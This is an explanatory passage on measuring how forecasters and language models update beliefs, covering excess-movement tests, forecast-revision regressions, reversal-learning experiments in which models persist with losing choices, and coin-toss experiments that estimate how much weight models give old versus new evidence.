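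The tests become more useful once the observer knows what happened and adds the outcome, 1 or 0, to the end of each stream. Suppose that a forecaster always says π and that a share q of the events actually happen. Its only movement is the final jump from π to the truth, which averages q(1 − π)² + (1 − q)π². Subtracting the starting uncertainty gives

excess movement = (q − π)(1 − 2π)

| Fixed forecast π | True frequency q | Movement | Starting uncertainty | Excess |
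|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The forecaster that says 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.6 now clearly fails the test. With 50 independent questions, its average excess would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. But overreaction produces an excess of the same sign, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that this forecaster changes its forecasts too much, even though it never changes them. The observer can avoid this mistake by separately calculating the movement that occurs before the outcome is known.

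A forecaster that is certain (π = 1) has no uncertainty to lose, and its excess is 1 − q. A single event that fails to happen is enough to reject this dogmatic prior, so it is easy to expose if the question resolves to the outcome the agent excluded.

When the forecast π is 0.5, the factor 1 − 2π is zero, so the test detects no error even if 90% of the events happen. A calibration check would detect the error by comparing 0.5 with 0.9. Neither test detects a forecaster that always gives the true base rate. If 60% of questions resolve as yes and the agent says 0.6 every time, it is calibrated and has no excess movement, even though it ignores all news.

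The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent that follows Bayes' rule can fail the test. The martingale property holds on average under the agent's own probabilities, but an observer sees real frequencies, which may differ. Suppose the agent that gives option A a 0.9 chance of being good meets many such options, and only half are good. Payoffs then come 50% of the time instead of the 74% the agent expects. Its belief after one trial averages 0.83, so an observer could predict the fall from 0.90. The excess movement is 0.05, even though every update is correct. The change is predictable because experience is correcting a wrong prior. A slow learner with a strong but mistaken prior can therefore fail the test even when a fixed heuristic passes it.

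An observer needs some idea of how much the news should have mattered to detect a forecaster that always gives the base rate. An experimenter can control the evidence, as in tests with coin-toss records. For real events, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses changes in the combined forecasts of many people as its reference. If the crowd moves from 0.3 to 0.7 after an announcement and a model that has read the announcement stays at 0.3, the model has probably given it too little weight. The volunteers' 20% excess movement is a reason to be cautious about individual forecasters, but the near balance in betting prices suggests that combining many people's views removes much of the error.

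An agent that cannot judge the strength of its evidence can sometimes forecast most accurately by leaving its beliefs unchanged. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, accuracy on 80 questions fell from 70.4 to at most 65.7 when explicit Bayesian updates replaced the agent's stated probabilities. On this scale, a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In one version, accuracy was highest when the system shrank every update to zero and so ignored the search results.

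### Forecast errors and forecast revisions

Economists often study forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation, and for these the movement test needs extra information. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but inflation has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin show that any path of expected values, however wild, could be very likely for a Bayesian in some environment. The standard test for sluggish updating of such forecasts is a regression that Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published in 2015:

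outcome − new forecast = constant + K × (new forecast − old forecast) + error

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) explains how to read it: a positive K means underreaction and a negative K means overreaction. Suppose that news should raise a forecast of inflation from 2% to 4%, but the forecaster moves only to 3%. The forecast has risen by one point and is still, on average, one point too low. More generally, if a forecaster covers a fraction G of the proper distance, the part still missing is (1 − G)/G times the revision, so

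K = (1 − G) ÷ G

A forecaster that moves half the way has a K of 1, and one that moves a quarter of the way has a K of 3. A forecaster that overshoots by a quarter has a K of −0.2. As G approaches zero, K grows without limit, so the test gives its strongest signal for an agent that hardly moves. When G is zero, there are no revisions, the formula divides by zero, and the regression can't estimate K. A researcher who drops the cases without revisions, or treats the missing coefficient as a zero, would therefore miss the agents that never update, which matter most here.

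The result also depends on whether the researcher uses individual forecasts or their average. Suppose many forecasters start from 2%, the truth is 4%, and each receives a private reading that is as uncertain as the starting forecast. By Bayes' rule, each should move halfway toward its own reading. The average forecast rises to 3% because the errors in the readings cancel out. This average has a K of 1, as if everyone were sluggish, although each forecaster has updated correctly and has a K of zero. The average lags because no forecaster has seen the others' information.

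This matters for AI forecasters because developers often run an agent several times and average the answers. The agent that followed the WorldAtlas question was one of five runs, which searched different pages and reached different conclusions. Averaging can improve accuracy, but a regression on the averaged forecasts could show underreaction even if no single run underreacts. A test of the agent's updating should use the revisions within each run.

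*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* had GPT form expectations from news articles and compared them with a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters. It then used GPT's expectations in place of the professionals' revisions in the regression and found that they predicted the professionals' errors. This means the news GPT had read contained information that the professionals had not fully used. It does not show whether GPT itself underreacts. Testing that would require GPT's own forecasts before and after each batch of news, along with the eventual outcomes.

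## Reward reversals: how long language models persist with a losing choice

An agent that ignores all news can pass the tests on forecast streams, because those tests do not use the evidence. In a reversal-learning experiment, the experimenter controls both the evidence and when the right answer changes. The subject repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from wins and losses which is better. Then, without warning, the other option becomes better. Psychologists use such tasks to measure perseveration, which means continuing to choose the option that used to be better.

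### The planet game

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on this kind of task. On each of 250 trials, the model picked planet E or planet V and gained or lost 100 coins. The game was always in one of three hidden states. In the first, E won 80% of the time and V won 20%. In the second, both won half the time, and in the third, E won 20% and V won 80%. The prompt listed every earlier choice and outcome, and stated that the better planet might change several times and would sometimes lose.

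A state ended once the model had picked the better planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. On the fixed schedule, the three states came in a set order. On the random schedule, the next state was a random pick from the other two. Each model played 200 games on each schedule.

| | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Expected wins lost after a change | Total wins |
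|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 4.6 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 131 |
| Humans | 0.495 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 137 |

All three models nearly always stayed with a planet after a win. After a loss, people switched about half the time. Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched about a quarter of the time on the fixed schedule, and DeepSeek switched after about one loss in 29.

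The two planets' chances of winning average 50% in every state, so a player choosing at random would expect 125 wins. On the fixed schedule, GPT-5.2 won slightly fewer than that, and DeepSeek won far fewer. Persistence lowers the score because the game changes state soon after a player settles on the better planet, but stays in the same state for 16 trials if the player has settled on the worse one.

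### What the perseveration figures count

DeepSeek's average perseveration of 19.6 trials is longer than any single state, which lasts at most 16. This is possible because Wang and colleagues' formula starts counting when a new state begins and stops only when the model first departs from the old favorite, even if the state has changed again by then. Suppose V is better for 16 trials and then E becomes better again. A model that picks E throughout makes 16 poor choices followed by good ones, and the formula counts them all as perseveration.

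Under the random schedule, the formula also counts some correct choices as perseveration. After a state in which E is better, the next state is equally likely to favor V or to be a tie, and the state after a tie is equally likely to favor either planet. So the old favorite is again the best choice in a quarter of the states that the formula counts. This explains at least part of the researchers' conclusion that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent yet harmed their performance less. The random schedule also used the same rule for ending a state, so it made the next state harder to predict without making changes more frequent by design.

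The regret figures are safer because they stop when the state does. Regret adds up, trial by trial, how much lower the chosen planet's chance of winning was than the better planet's. A model that picked the worse planet for all 16 trials would lose 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 expected wins. DeepSeek lost 8.1 on the fixed schedule, so it really did spend most of its time on the wrong planet. (The researchers report this as 812 coins, at 100 coins per win, although turning a loss into a win is worth 200.)

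### When staying would be rational

A low rate of switching after losses can be reasonable. The better planet loses a fifth of the time, so a player who left it after every loss would give up good choices. How many losses a player should tolerate depends on the hazard rate, which is the actual or assumed probability that the environment changes on a given trial.

Consider a simpler game without ties, in which one option wins 80% of the time, the other wins 20%, and the two sometimes trade places. As with the good and bad versions of option A earlier, each loss multiplies the odds of the worse case, here a reversal, by 4, and each win divides them by 4. If h is the hazard rate and n is the number of losses minus the number of wins since a possible reversal, then, for small h,

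odds that the options have traded places ≈ h × 4ⁿ

The player should switch when these odds pass 1. The table gives the exact results for a Bayesian player who has just had a long series of wins.

| Assumed hazard rate | Straight losses before the player should switch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A strong prior in favor of stability therefore justifies little persistence. If a player stays with an option for twenty more trials and sees 16 losses and 4 wins, the odds of a reversal rise by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. Staying to the end is rational only if the assumed hazard rate is below about one in 17 million. At that rate, the chance of even one reversal in 250 trials would be about one in 67,000, although players were told in the prompt that the better planet might change several times.

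Twenty trials is close to DeepSeek's average perseveration, but part of that average may come from later states, so a single full state of sixteen trials is a fairer test. Choosing the worse planet for sixteen trials brings 12.8 losses and 3.2 wins on average, which multiplies the odds that a reversal has happened by about 600,000. A player who stayed throughout would still have to believe that reversals almost never happen.

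Gemini and GPT-5.2 are closer to reasonable. Seven trials with the worse planet bring about 5.6 losses and 1.4 wins, which is consistent with a hazard rate of about one in 340. That is less than one change per game, which is too low here, but a player could plausibly start with such a prior. Three trials, about the human average, correspond to a rate of roughly one in 12. These estimates are rough because the averages combine quick and slow switches.

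The factor of 4 is the weakest assumption, because the prompt never stated the winning chances. A player who thought the better planet won 60% of the time and the other 40% would multiply the odds by only 1.5 after each loss. The same 16 losses and 4 wins would raise the odds by a factor of about 130, and staying would make sense if reversals came less than once in 130 trials. DeepSeek could have held such a belief early in the game. But its history soon contained evidence of a much larger difference, so a learner with this belief should have switched more quickly as the game went on. Averages over whole games can't show whether DeepSeek did. Comparing its first few reversals with its last few would help to distinguish a learner that started with a poor model from an agent that follows a fixed heuristic of repeating its last choice.

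Evidence from another task also counts against a strong prior as the general explanation. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) showed 14 language models inputs that broke a simple rule but fitted a richer one. After three of these inputs, the models' predictions had moved only 9% to 43% as far as they should have. A Bayesian learner with a prior of even 0.5% on the richer rule would have moved more than 80% of the way. The models reacted to the simple rule's failures but not to the richer rule that would have explained them, and none of their 126 response curves matched a Bayesian learner with any prior on the richer rule.

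### How people adjust to volatility

A learner can also estimate the hazard rate from experience. In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose between two options in a stable period and in a volatile one, when the better option kept switching. An ideal Bayesian learner gives recent outcomes more weight in the volatile period, because older outcomes may no longer indicate which option is better. People did the same, with higher fitted learning rates in the volatile period.

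People don't adjust enough, however. In a study published in 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu told subjects how likely a change was and how informative each signal was, but the subjects responded strongly to the signals themselves and too little to this information. They underreacted when changes were likely and signals were clear, and overreacted when changes were unlikely and signals were noisy. The planet game has frequent changes and fairly clear signals, so some underreaction would be unsurprising even in people.

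Surprise should not always speed up learning. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes an experiment by Nassar and colleagues in which some blocks contained lasting changes and others contained isolated outliers. People's learning rates rose with surprise in the blocks with lasting changes and fell with surprise in the blocks with outliers. An agent that barely responds to a surprising loss may therefore have treated the loss as an outlier.

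An experimenter could test a language model this way by running one game with a reversal about every 15 trials and another with a reversal every 100. An agent that learns the hazard rate should eventually switch after fewer losses in the first game. An agent with a fixed hazard rate, or one that follows a fixed rule about losses, would switch after the same run of losses in both games.

### Learning rates and determinism

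Wang and colleagues tried to find the cause of each model's persistence by fitting a reinforcement-learning model to its choices. This model keeps a value Q for each planet, starting at 0. It codes a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and updates the chosen planet's value after every trial:

new Q = old Q + η × (outcome − old Q)

The learning rate η is the fraction of the gap that one outcome closes. The researchers allowed one rate for wins and another for losses. A second formula turns the values into a choice:

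P(choose E) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (Q of E − Q of V)))

The parameter β measures how deterministic the agent's choices are. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high β it nearly always takes the option with the higher value, even when the difference is small.

| | η for wins | η for losses | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
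| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

If these results are taken at face value, DeepSeek persists because it learns almost nothing from losses. Gemini learns equally well from wins and losses but is slow to act on what it learns because its choices are highly deterministic. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy based on the cause. A model that makes weak use of losses might be required to explain what each loss implies, while one that suppresses the alternative might be required to evaluate the option it did not choose.

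However, two agents with very different parameters can persist in the same way. Suppose both value A at 0.6 and B at −0.6, and A then starts to lose every time. The first agent has a loss rate of 0.02 and a β of 2.5, so its value for A falls only to 0.45 after five losses. The second has a loss rate of 0.2 and a β of 11. Its value for A falls to −0.48, but its high β makes it likely to choose A even when A's value is only slightly above B's. Each agent has about a 74% chance of choosing A again after all five losses, without once switching to B.

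Longer losing runs distinguish the two agents. The first has a 48% chance of continuing to choose A through ten straight losses, whereas the second almost never does, because by the seventh loss it values A less than B. But a planet that wins 20% of the time has only about an 11% chance of losing ten times in a row, so the planet game rarely produces the data needed to tell these agents apart.

The published fits show signs of the same problem. DeepSeek switched after losses about equally often on the two schedules, yet its estimated β more than doubled. Wang and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which each outcome moves the other planet's value in the opposite direction. In that version, DeepSeek's β is about 2.5 on both schedules. Gemini's learning rates on the fixed schedule are no longer equal; they are 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. The researchers therefore treat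 the parameters as descriptions within a model, not as psychological constants.

Economists ran into this difficulty when they tried to infer how people learn to play games. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players with known learning rules and found that four standard methods all had trouble recovering those rules. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, found that treating players with different parameters as one typical player can severely bias comparisons between reinforcement learning and belief learning. The bias favors reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid off, over belief learning, in which they respond to what they expect others to do. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, cite both results as part of their reason for leaving much of this work out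 of their survey.

Wang's team avoided the crudest form of Wilcox's problem by fitting separate parameters to each game. But both of their models are reinforcement-learning models, and neither includes a belief about whether the planets have traded places, so the fits can't show whether a language model has one. The team acknowledges that when someone detects a change, the fitted model may account for it with a very high learning rate, like the one found for humans.

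Even a good fit to a subject's choices is weak evidence that a model explains them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a rule that just repeats earlier choices predicted behavior in a reversal task reasonably well. Most choices in such a task are repeats, so a model can predict them without explaining the few trials on which the subject changes course. A better check is to let the fitted model make its own choices in the task and see whether it reverses.

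### Learning more from wins than from losses

DeepSeek's near-zero learning from losses is an extreme case of a pattern already found in older models. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude 1.2 choose between slot machines whose payoff rates stayed fixed. Claude 1.2's fitted learning rate was 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones. The team found the same asymmetry in seven other language models and a weaker form of it in people.

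When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's disappointing results than from its good ones. For both the chosen and unchosen machines, it gave more weight to evidence that its choice had been right. This asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small agents by meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent that has a memory is rewarded for doing well across many such tasks. These agents developed the same three patterns. Because this training pushes agents toward Bayes-optimal behavior, the researchers suggest that the asymmetry may be a rational response to the task rather than a bias. Simulations they cite partly support this. Learning more from good news helps when both options rarely give a reward, because it magnifies the difference between them.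 Learning more from bad news also helps, but when both options give rewards often.

The asymmetry may also come from the fitting method. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a Bayesian player who starts with no preference and sees the results of both options. After t observations of an option, the player's next estimate moves 1/(t + 3) of the way toward the new outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. The rate is 1/5 after two observations and 1/23 after twenty. When Godara fitted a model with constant learning rates to this player's choices, the player falsely appeared to favor confirming evidence. A falling learning rate makes a player switch less often over time, and a model with constant rates can reproduce that only by using different rates for good and bad news. Katahira had earlier found that a tendency to repeat choices can produce the same false appearance of bias.

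This makes DeepSeek's loss rate of 0.03 an unreliable measure of what it learned. The persistence is real, because the raw switching rate of 0.035 does not depend on any fitted model. But the falling learning rate of Godara's player is right only for a stable world. When rewards can reverse, the learning rate has to stay well above zero or rise again when the evidence suggests a change.

Persistence can also be harmless when the odds of reward are stable. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), the same team gave earlier models two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. With the least random settings, the models picked one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. Switching would not have helped, since the other option was no better. The fitted determinism was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers had allowed, so it shows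 only that the best-fitting value was high.

### Quick switching without beliefs

An agent that quickly leaves a losing option may still have no beliefs about it. It could be following a fixed heuristic, "repeat a choice that won and change one that lost", which uses only the last outcome. If one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent following this rule picks the better one 80% of the time and wins 68% of trials. In the planet game it would win about 145 times, more than any of the three models.

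*Reflection-Bench* (2024) tested 16 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found signs of a win-stay, lose-switch rule in most of them. In a game with one reversal, the lowest scorers never adapted, while most others followed this rule. The benchmark then made one option always win and the other always lose, and swapped them every two trials. A model that worked out the cycle could have switched before losing, but none did so in 20 cycles.

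One way to detect the rule is to compare how an agent responds to single losses that follow different histories. An agent using the rule switches options after every loss, whatever came before. In the simplified game with a hazard rate of one in 16, a Bayesian player stays after the first loss that follows a long series of wins and switches after the second.

### Newer models and room to reason

The models in the planet game had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning, and all three now have successors. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how much written reasoning can matter. Their subjects pressed buttons to find the one that produced red 90% of the time instead of 50%. After 15 presses, the probability that GPT-5's final answer was correct, given the evidence it had gathered,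 averaged only 52% when it had little room to reason and 80% when it reasoned at length. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced errors from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but errors from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0. How long a model persists with a losing choice when it answers in one letter may therefore be a poor guide to how long it would persist if it could count its losses first.

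Some models adapt without written reasoning. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models built to return a quick decision with a probability for each option. In a game with reversals, a model called Jev chose the new best option on 37% of the first five trials after a reversal and on 85% of trials 15 to 19. Intern-Decision, a small open model, rose from 42% to 91%. Minitaur, a language model trained on human choices, picked the same option on all 800 trials, but its probability for that option varied from 0.56 to 0.93. This variation doesn't show that the model was responding to losses, but it does rule out a program with one constant output.

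A simpler test measures the model's beliefs without asking it to make a choice. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model read a thousand numbers scattered around 300, followed by numbers scattered around 700. The average of its predictions, which reflects what it believed, soon settled near 700. Their spread, which reflects its uncertainty, widened after the change and took longer to return to normal.

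Newer models with reasoning can still persist with a losing choice when working as agents. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session, and calls to the others returned only a failure message. When a group that had never worked before became the right one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to call it on about a third of turns. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, mainly because it often called several groups at once. Its accuracy score was low because the score penalizes extra calls, so the low score did not mean it was stuck on a failing group.

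Ye then added an instruction to reuse the most recently successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but made little difference to MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The first two models could evidently detect failures and act on them, so their earlier behavior was a default that a prompt can change. But the instruction was itself a win-stay, lose-switch rule, which a model can follow well without estimating which tools are reliable.

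Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task that such a rule cannot solve. The subject learned whether to answer left or right to each of four invented words. At a reversal, the correct answers to all four words flipped at once. A subject that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every one, while a subject that has inferred that there are two hidden contexts can make one mistake and then correctly answer a word it has not yet seen since the reversal.

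In some sessions, language models' accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80% right after the first error, compared with more than 90% for people. In others, it recovered slowly, as it would if the model were relearning each word. Quick recovery was less common in language models than in people, and more common in larger open models than in smaller ones. When the researchers trained a model's upper layers to represent the context separately from the words, sessions with quick recovery became 2.7 times as frequent. This suggests that slow recovery came partly from how the model represented the task, and more trials of the same kind would not necessarily fix that problem.

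## Coin-toss records: measuring how much evidence a belief is worth

In a reversal game, how soon a player should leave a losing option depends on how much evidence supports its current belief, which can't be determined from a prediction alone. Suppose one observer has seen 1 head in 2 coin tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started out treating every rate of heads as equally likely, both now give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head raises the first observer's estimate to 0.60 but the second's to only 0.51, because the second estimate is based on more tosses.

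Li and colleagues measured how much evidence a language model's belief is worth by setting up a belief about a coin, adding new tosses and recording how far the model's answer moved. They express a belief's weight as a number of new tosses, which puts slow learners and stuck agents on the same scale, with infinite weight for a belief that never changes.

### The exchange rate between old and new evidence

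Each prompt describes a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads. The researchers then set a belief about that probability in one of several ways.

| Method | What the model receives | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Up to 64 tosses, written out in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The number of heads and tails in those tosses | The number of tosses |
| Told rate | A source's estimate, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on trust in the source |
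| Instruction | An order to assume a particular probability | Infinite |
| Steering vector | A short record, plus a change to the model's activations | The same as for the record it imitates |

Next the researchers add new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% are heads. In most tests they then ask the model either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same figure for both. In other tests they read the probability the model assigns to heads as the next item in the sequence, without asking for an estimate.

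They fit a straight-line equation to the answers:

answer = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + S × (new proportion of heads)

Here a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how strongly the new tosses move the answer. If there are m new tosses, the weight is

w = m × a ÷ S

After a record of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer who started with no preference among rates estimates the probability of heads as the total number of heads plus one, divided by 82, which is the total number of tosses plus two.

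| | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 old tosses | 21/82 = 0.256 | 29/82 = 0.354 |
| 48 heads in 64 old tosses | 53/82 = 0.646 | 61/82 = 0.744 |

Raising the old proportion from 25% to 75% raises the answer by 0.390, so a is 0.390 ÷ 0.5, or 0.78. The same change in the new proportion raises the answer by 0.098, so S is 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78 ÷ 0.195 = 64, which equals the length of the record.

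Using a ratio makes the method robust to one common distortion. If a model pulled all its answers halfway toward 0.5, both slopes would halve and the weight would still be 64. But the ratio can't identify the source of an error. A weight of 32 fits both a model that has lost half of the old evidence and one that counts every new toss twice.

### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters and required them to answer without reasoning first. The correct figure in every cell of this table is 64.

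| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
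| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave every record too little weight, treating it as worth between 20 and 53 tosses instead of 64. They treated summaries as worth anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones, although the three largest weighed a record and its summary about equally when asked about the next toss.

These differences matter for agents whose software replaces a long log with a short summary. Suppose the log contains 48 heads in 64 tosses and the coin now lands heads only a quarter of the time. A belief worth w tosses falls to one half after about w new ones. If the measured weights held over longer runs, Qwen3.8-27B's estimate for the next 100 tosses would reach one half after about 38 new tosses with the full record and 151 with the summary. Qwen3.5-397B's would take about 20 with the full record and 9 with the summary,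 so summarizing the log would make the first model look too slow to update and the second too quick.

A simpler comparison, with no regression, supports this. The researchers paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, they moved it equally far in both cases.

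Even a line break changed how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's next-item prediction responded to the sixteen new tosses. S was 0.36, well above the correct 0.20, when the tosses began on a new line, and zero when they continued the old one. Someone who had tried only the second layout might have concluded that the model could not learn from new tosses.

### Counting before answering

The weights became nearly correct when Li and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B write out their reasoning before answering the next-toss question. A record or summary of 64 tosses was then worth 58 to 67 tosses. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

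The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's responses, the model's miscount implied a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of them the model gave the answer that matched its miscount. Counting also used many tokens. After a record of 64 tosses and a new batch, the three models used a median of about 1,900 to 11,000 tokens per answer.

The researchers also tested three proprietary models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72 but gave a summary only 39 to 49, while Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it usually reasoned briefly before answering. It is impossible to tell from the replies whether the other two models also did some computation first.

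After sixteen tosses, all three proprietary models almost abandoned a source's estimate, giving it only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. None of them revised a probability they were instructed to use, which amounts to giving it infinite weight. Infinite weight is not always a fault, and here it was correct because the strongest version of the instruction told them to use the given probability regardless of any observations.

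### One told rate, two questions

Whether Llama-3.1-8B revised the rate of heads it had been told depended on the question. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, it repeated that rate regardless of the new tosses. When they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the rate as much weight as 54 tosses.

Trust in the source cannot justify the first answer. Suppose the source puts the chance of heads at 75%, and an observer gives a 95% chance that the source is right and a 5% chance that its report is uninformative. After 4 heads in 16 tosses, the probability that the source is right falls to about 1%, and the forecast of heads falls from 0.74 to 0.28. To be undecided about the source after those tosses, the observer would have had to start with odds of about 1,700 to 1 in its favor, but the prompts gave its past accuracy as 95% or 55%.

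The model also had access to the evidence, since its next-toss answer changed in response to the same tosses in the same prompt, so only one readout was stuck, not the whole model. The first question may trigger a fixed heuristic of repeating a stated rate, but Llama's answer to that question hardly moved with written-out tosses even when the prompt gave no earlier evidence. It behaved as though it had a prior worth 887 tosses, so the insensitivity was not specific to the source.

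The next-item predictions showed nearly the opposite pattern. With 64 tosses in the record, Llama's prediction for the next item followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74 and the rate it was told with a slope of 0.01. Its estimate for the next 100 tosses followed the rate it was told with a slope of 0.99 and the record with a slope of 0.02. An experimenter could conclude that the model ignores testimony or that it ignores data, depending on which answer they measured.

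This helps to explain an earlier result from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), which measured next-word probabilities in small open models. All the models favored heads before they saw any flips. Telling them that the coin was biased had little effect on those without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing the models flips worked much better, and as few as three made a clear difference. The stated bias may have failed because the paper measured next-word probabilities, which such statements barely affect.

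They also showed models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Plain Bayesian counting fitted the models' predictions poorly, so they added a discount factor γ. Before counting each new flip, the Bayesian model multiplies its existing counts of heads and tails by γ, so older flips count for less. The total count therefore never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − γ), however long the record is.

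The fitted γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which limits its memory to about eight flips, and 0.47 for the instruction-trained version, which limits it to about two. The highest value among the eight models was 0.91, which allows about eleven. A few recent flips could outweigh all the earlier ones, so these models were far from stuck. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the departures from Bayes' rule to poor priors rather than poor updating, but discounting earlier flips this steeply makes sense only if the coin changes very often.

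*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn. Smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently pushed them too far toward 0 or 1.

### How to support a claim of "never"

An experimenter can't observe an infinite weight, only an S close to zero with some margin of error. If that margin includes zero, the data give only a lower limit on the weight, calculated from the largest S within the margin. For Llama's told rate, Li and colleagues put the lower limit at 13,102 tosses. With sixteen new tosses, S was therefore at most about 0.0012, so changing the new tosses from 25% to 75% heads moved the answer by no more than 0.0006.

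Noisier answers give a much weaker limit. Suppose a model's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, its old belief remains intact (a = 1), and the estimated S is zero. The table shows what an experimenter could conclude from 95% confidence intervals.

| New evidence | Answers collected | Largest plausible S | Belief is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tosses, 25% or 75% heads | 100 | 0.039 | 410 |
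| 16 tosses, 25% or 75% heads | 400 | 0.020 | 820 |
| 16 tosses, all heads or all tails | 100 | 0.020 | 820 |
| 64 tosses, 25% or 75% heads | 100 | 0.039 | 1,600 |
| 64 tosses, all heads or all tails | 400 | 0.010 | 6,500 |

Collecting four times as many answers doubles the limit, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Using evidence that is twice as extreme also doubles the limit. Showing the agent four times as many new tosses quadruples it, provided that the agent's answer still doesn't change.

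Longer and more extreme evidence also tests something different, because some beliefs hold for a while and then collapse. The observer who gave the source a 95% chance of being right would still give it 78% after two tails, but only 1% after twelve tails in sixteen tosses. A limit measured over sixteen tosses therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would keep its belief after a thousand.

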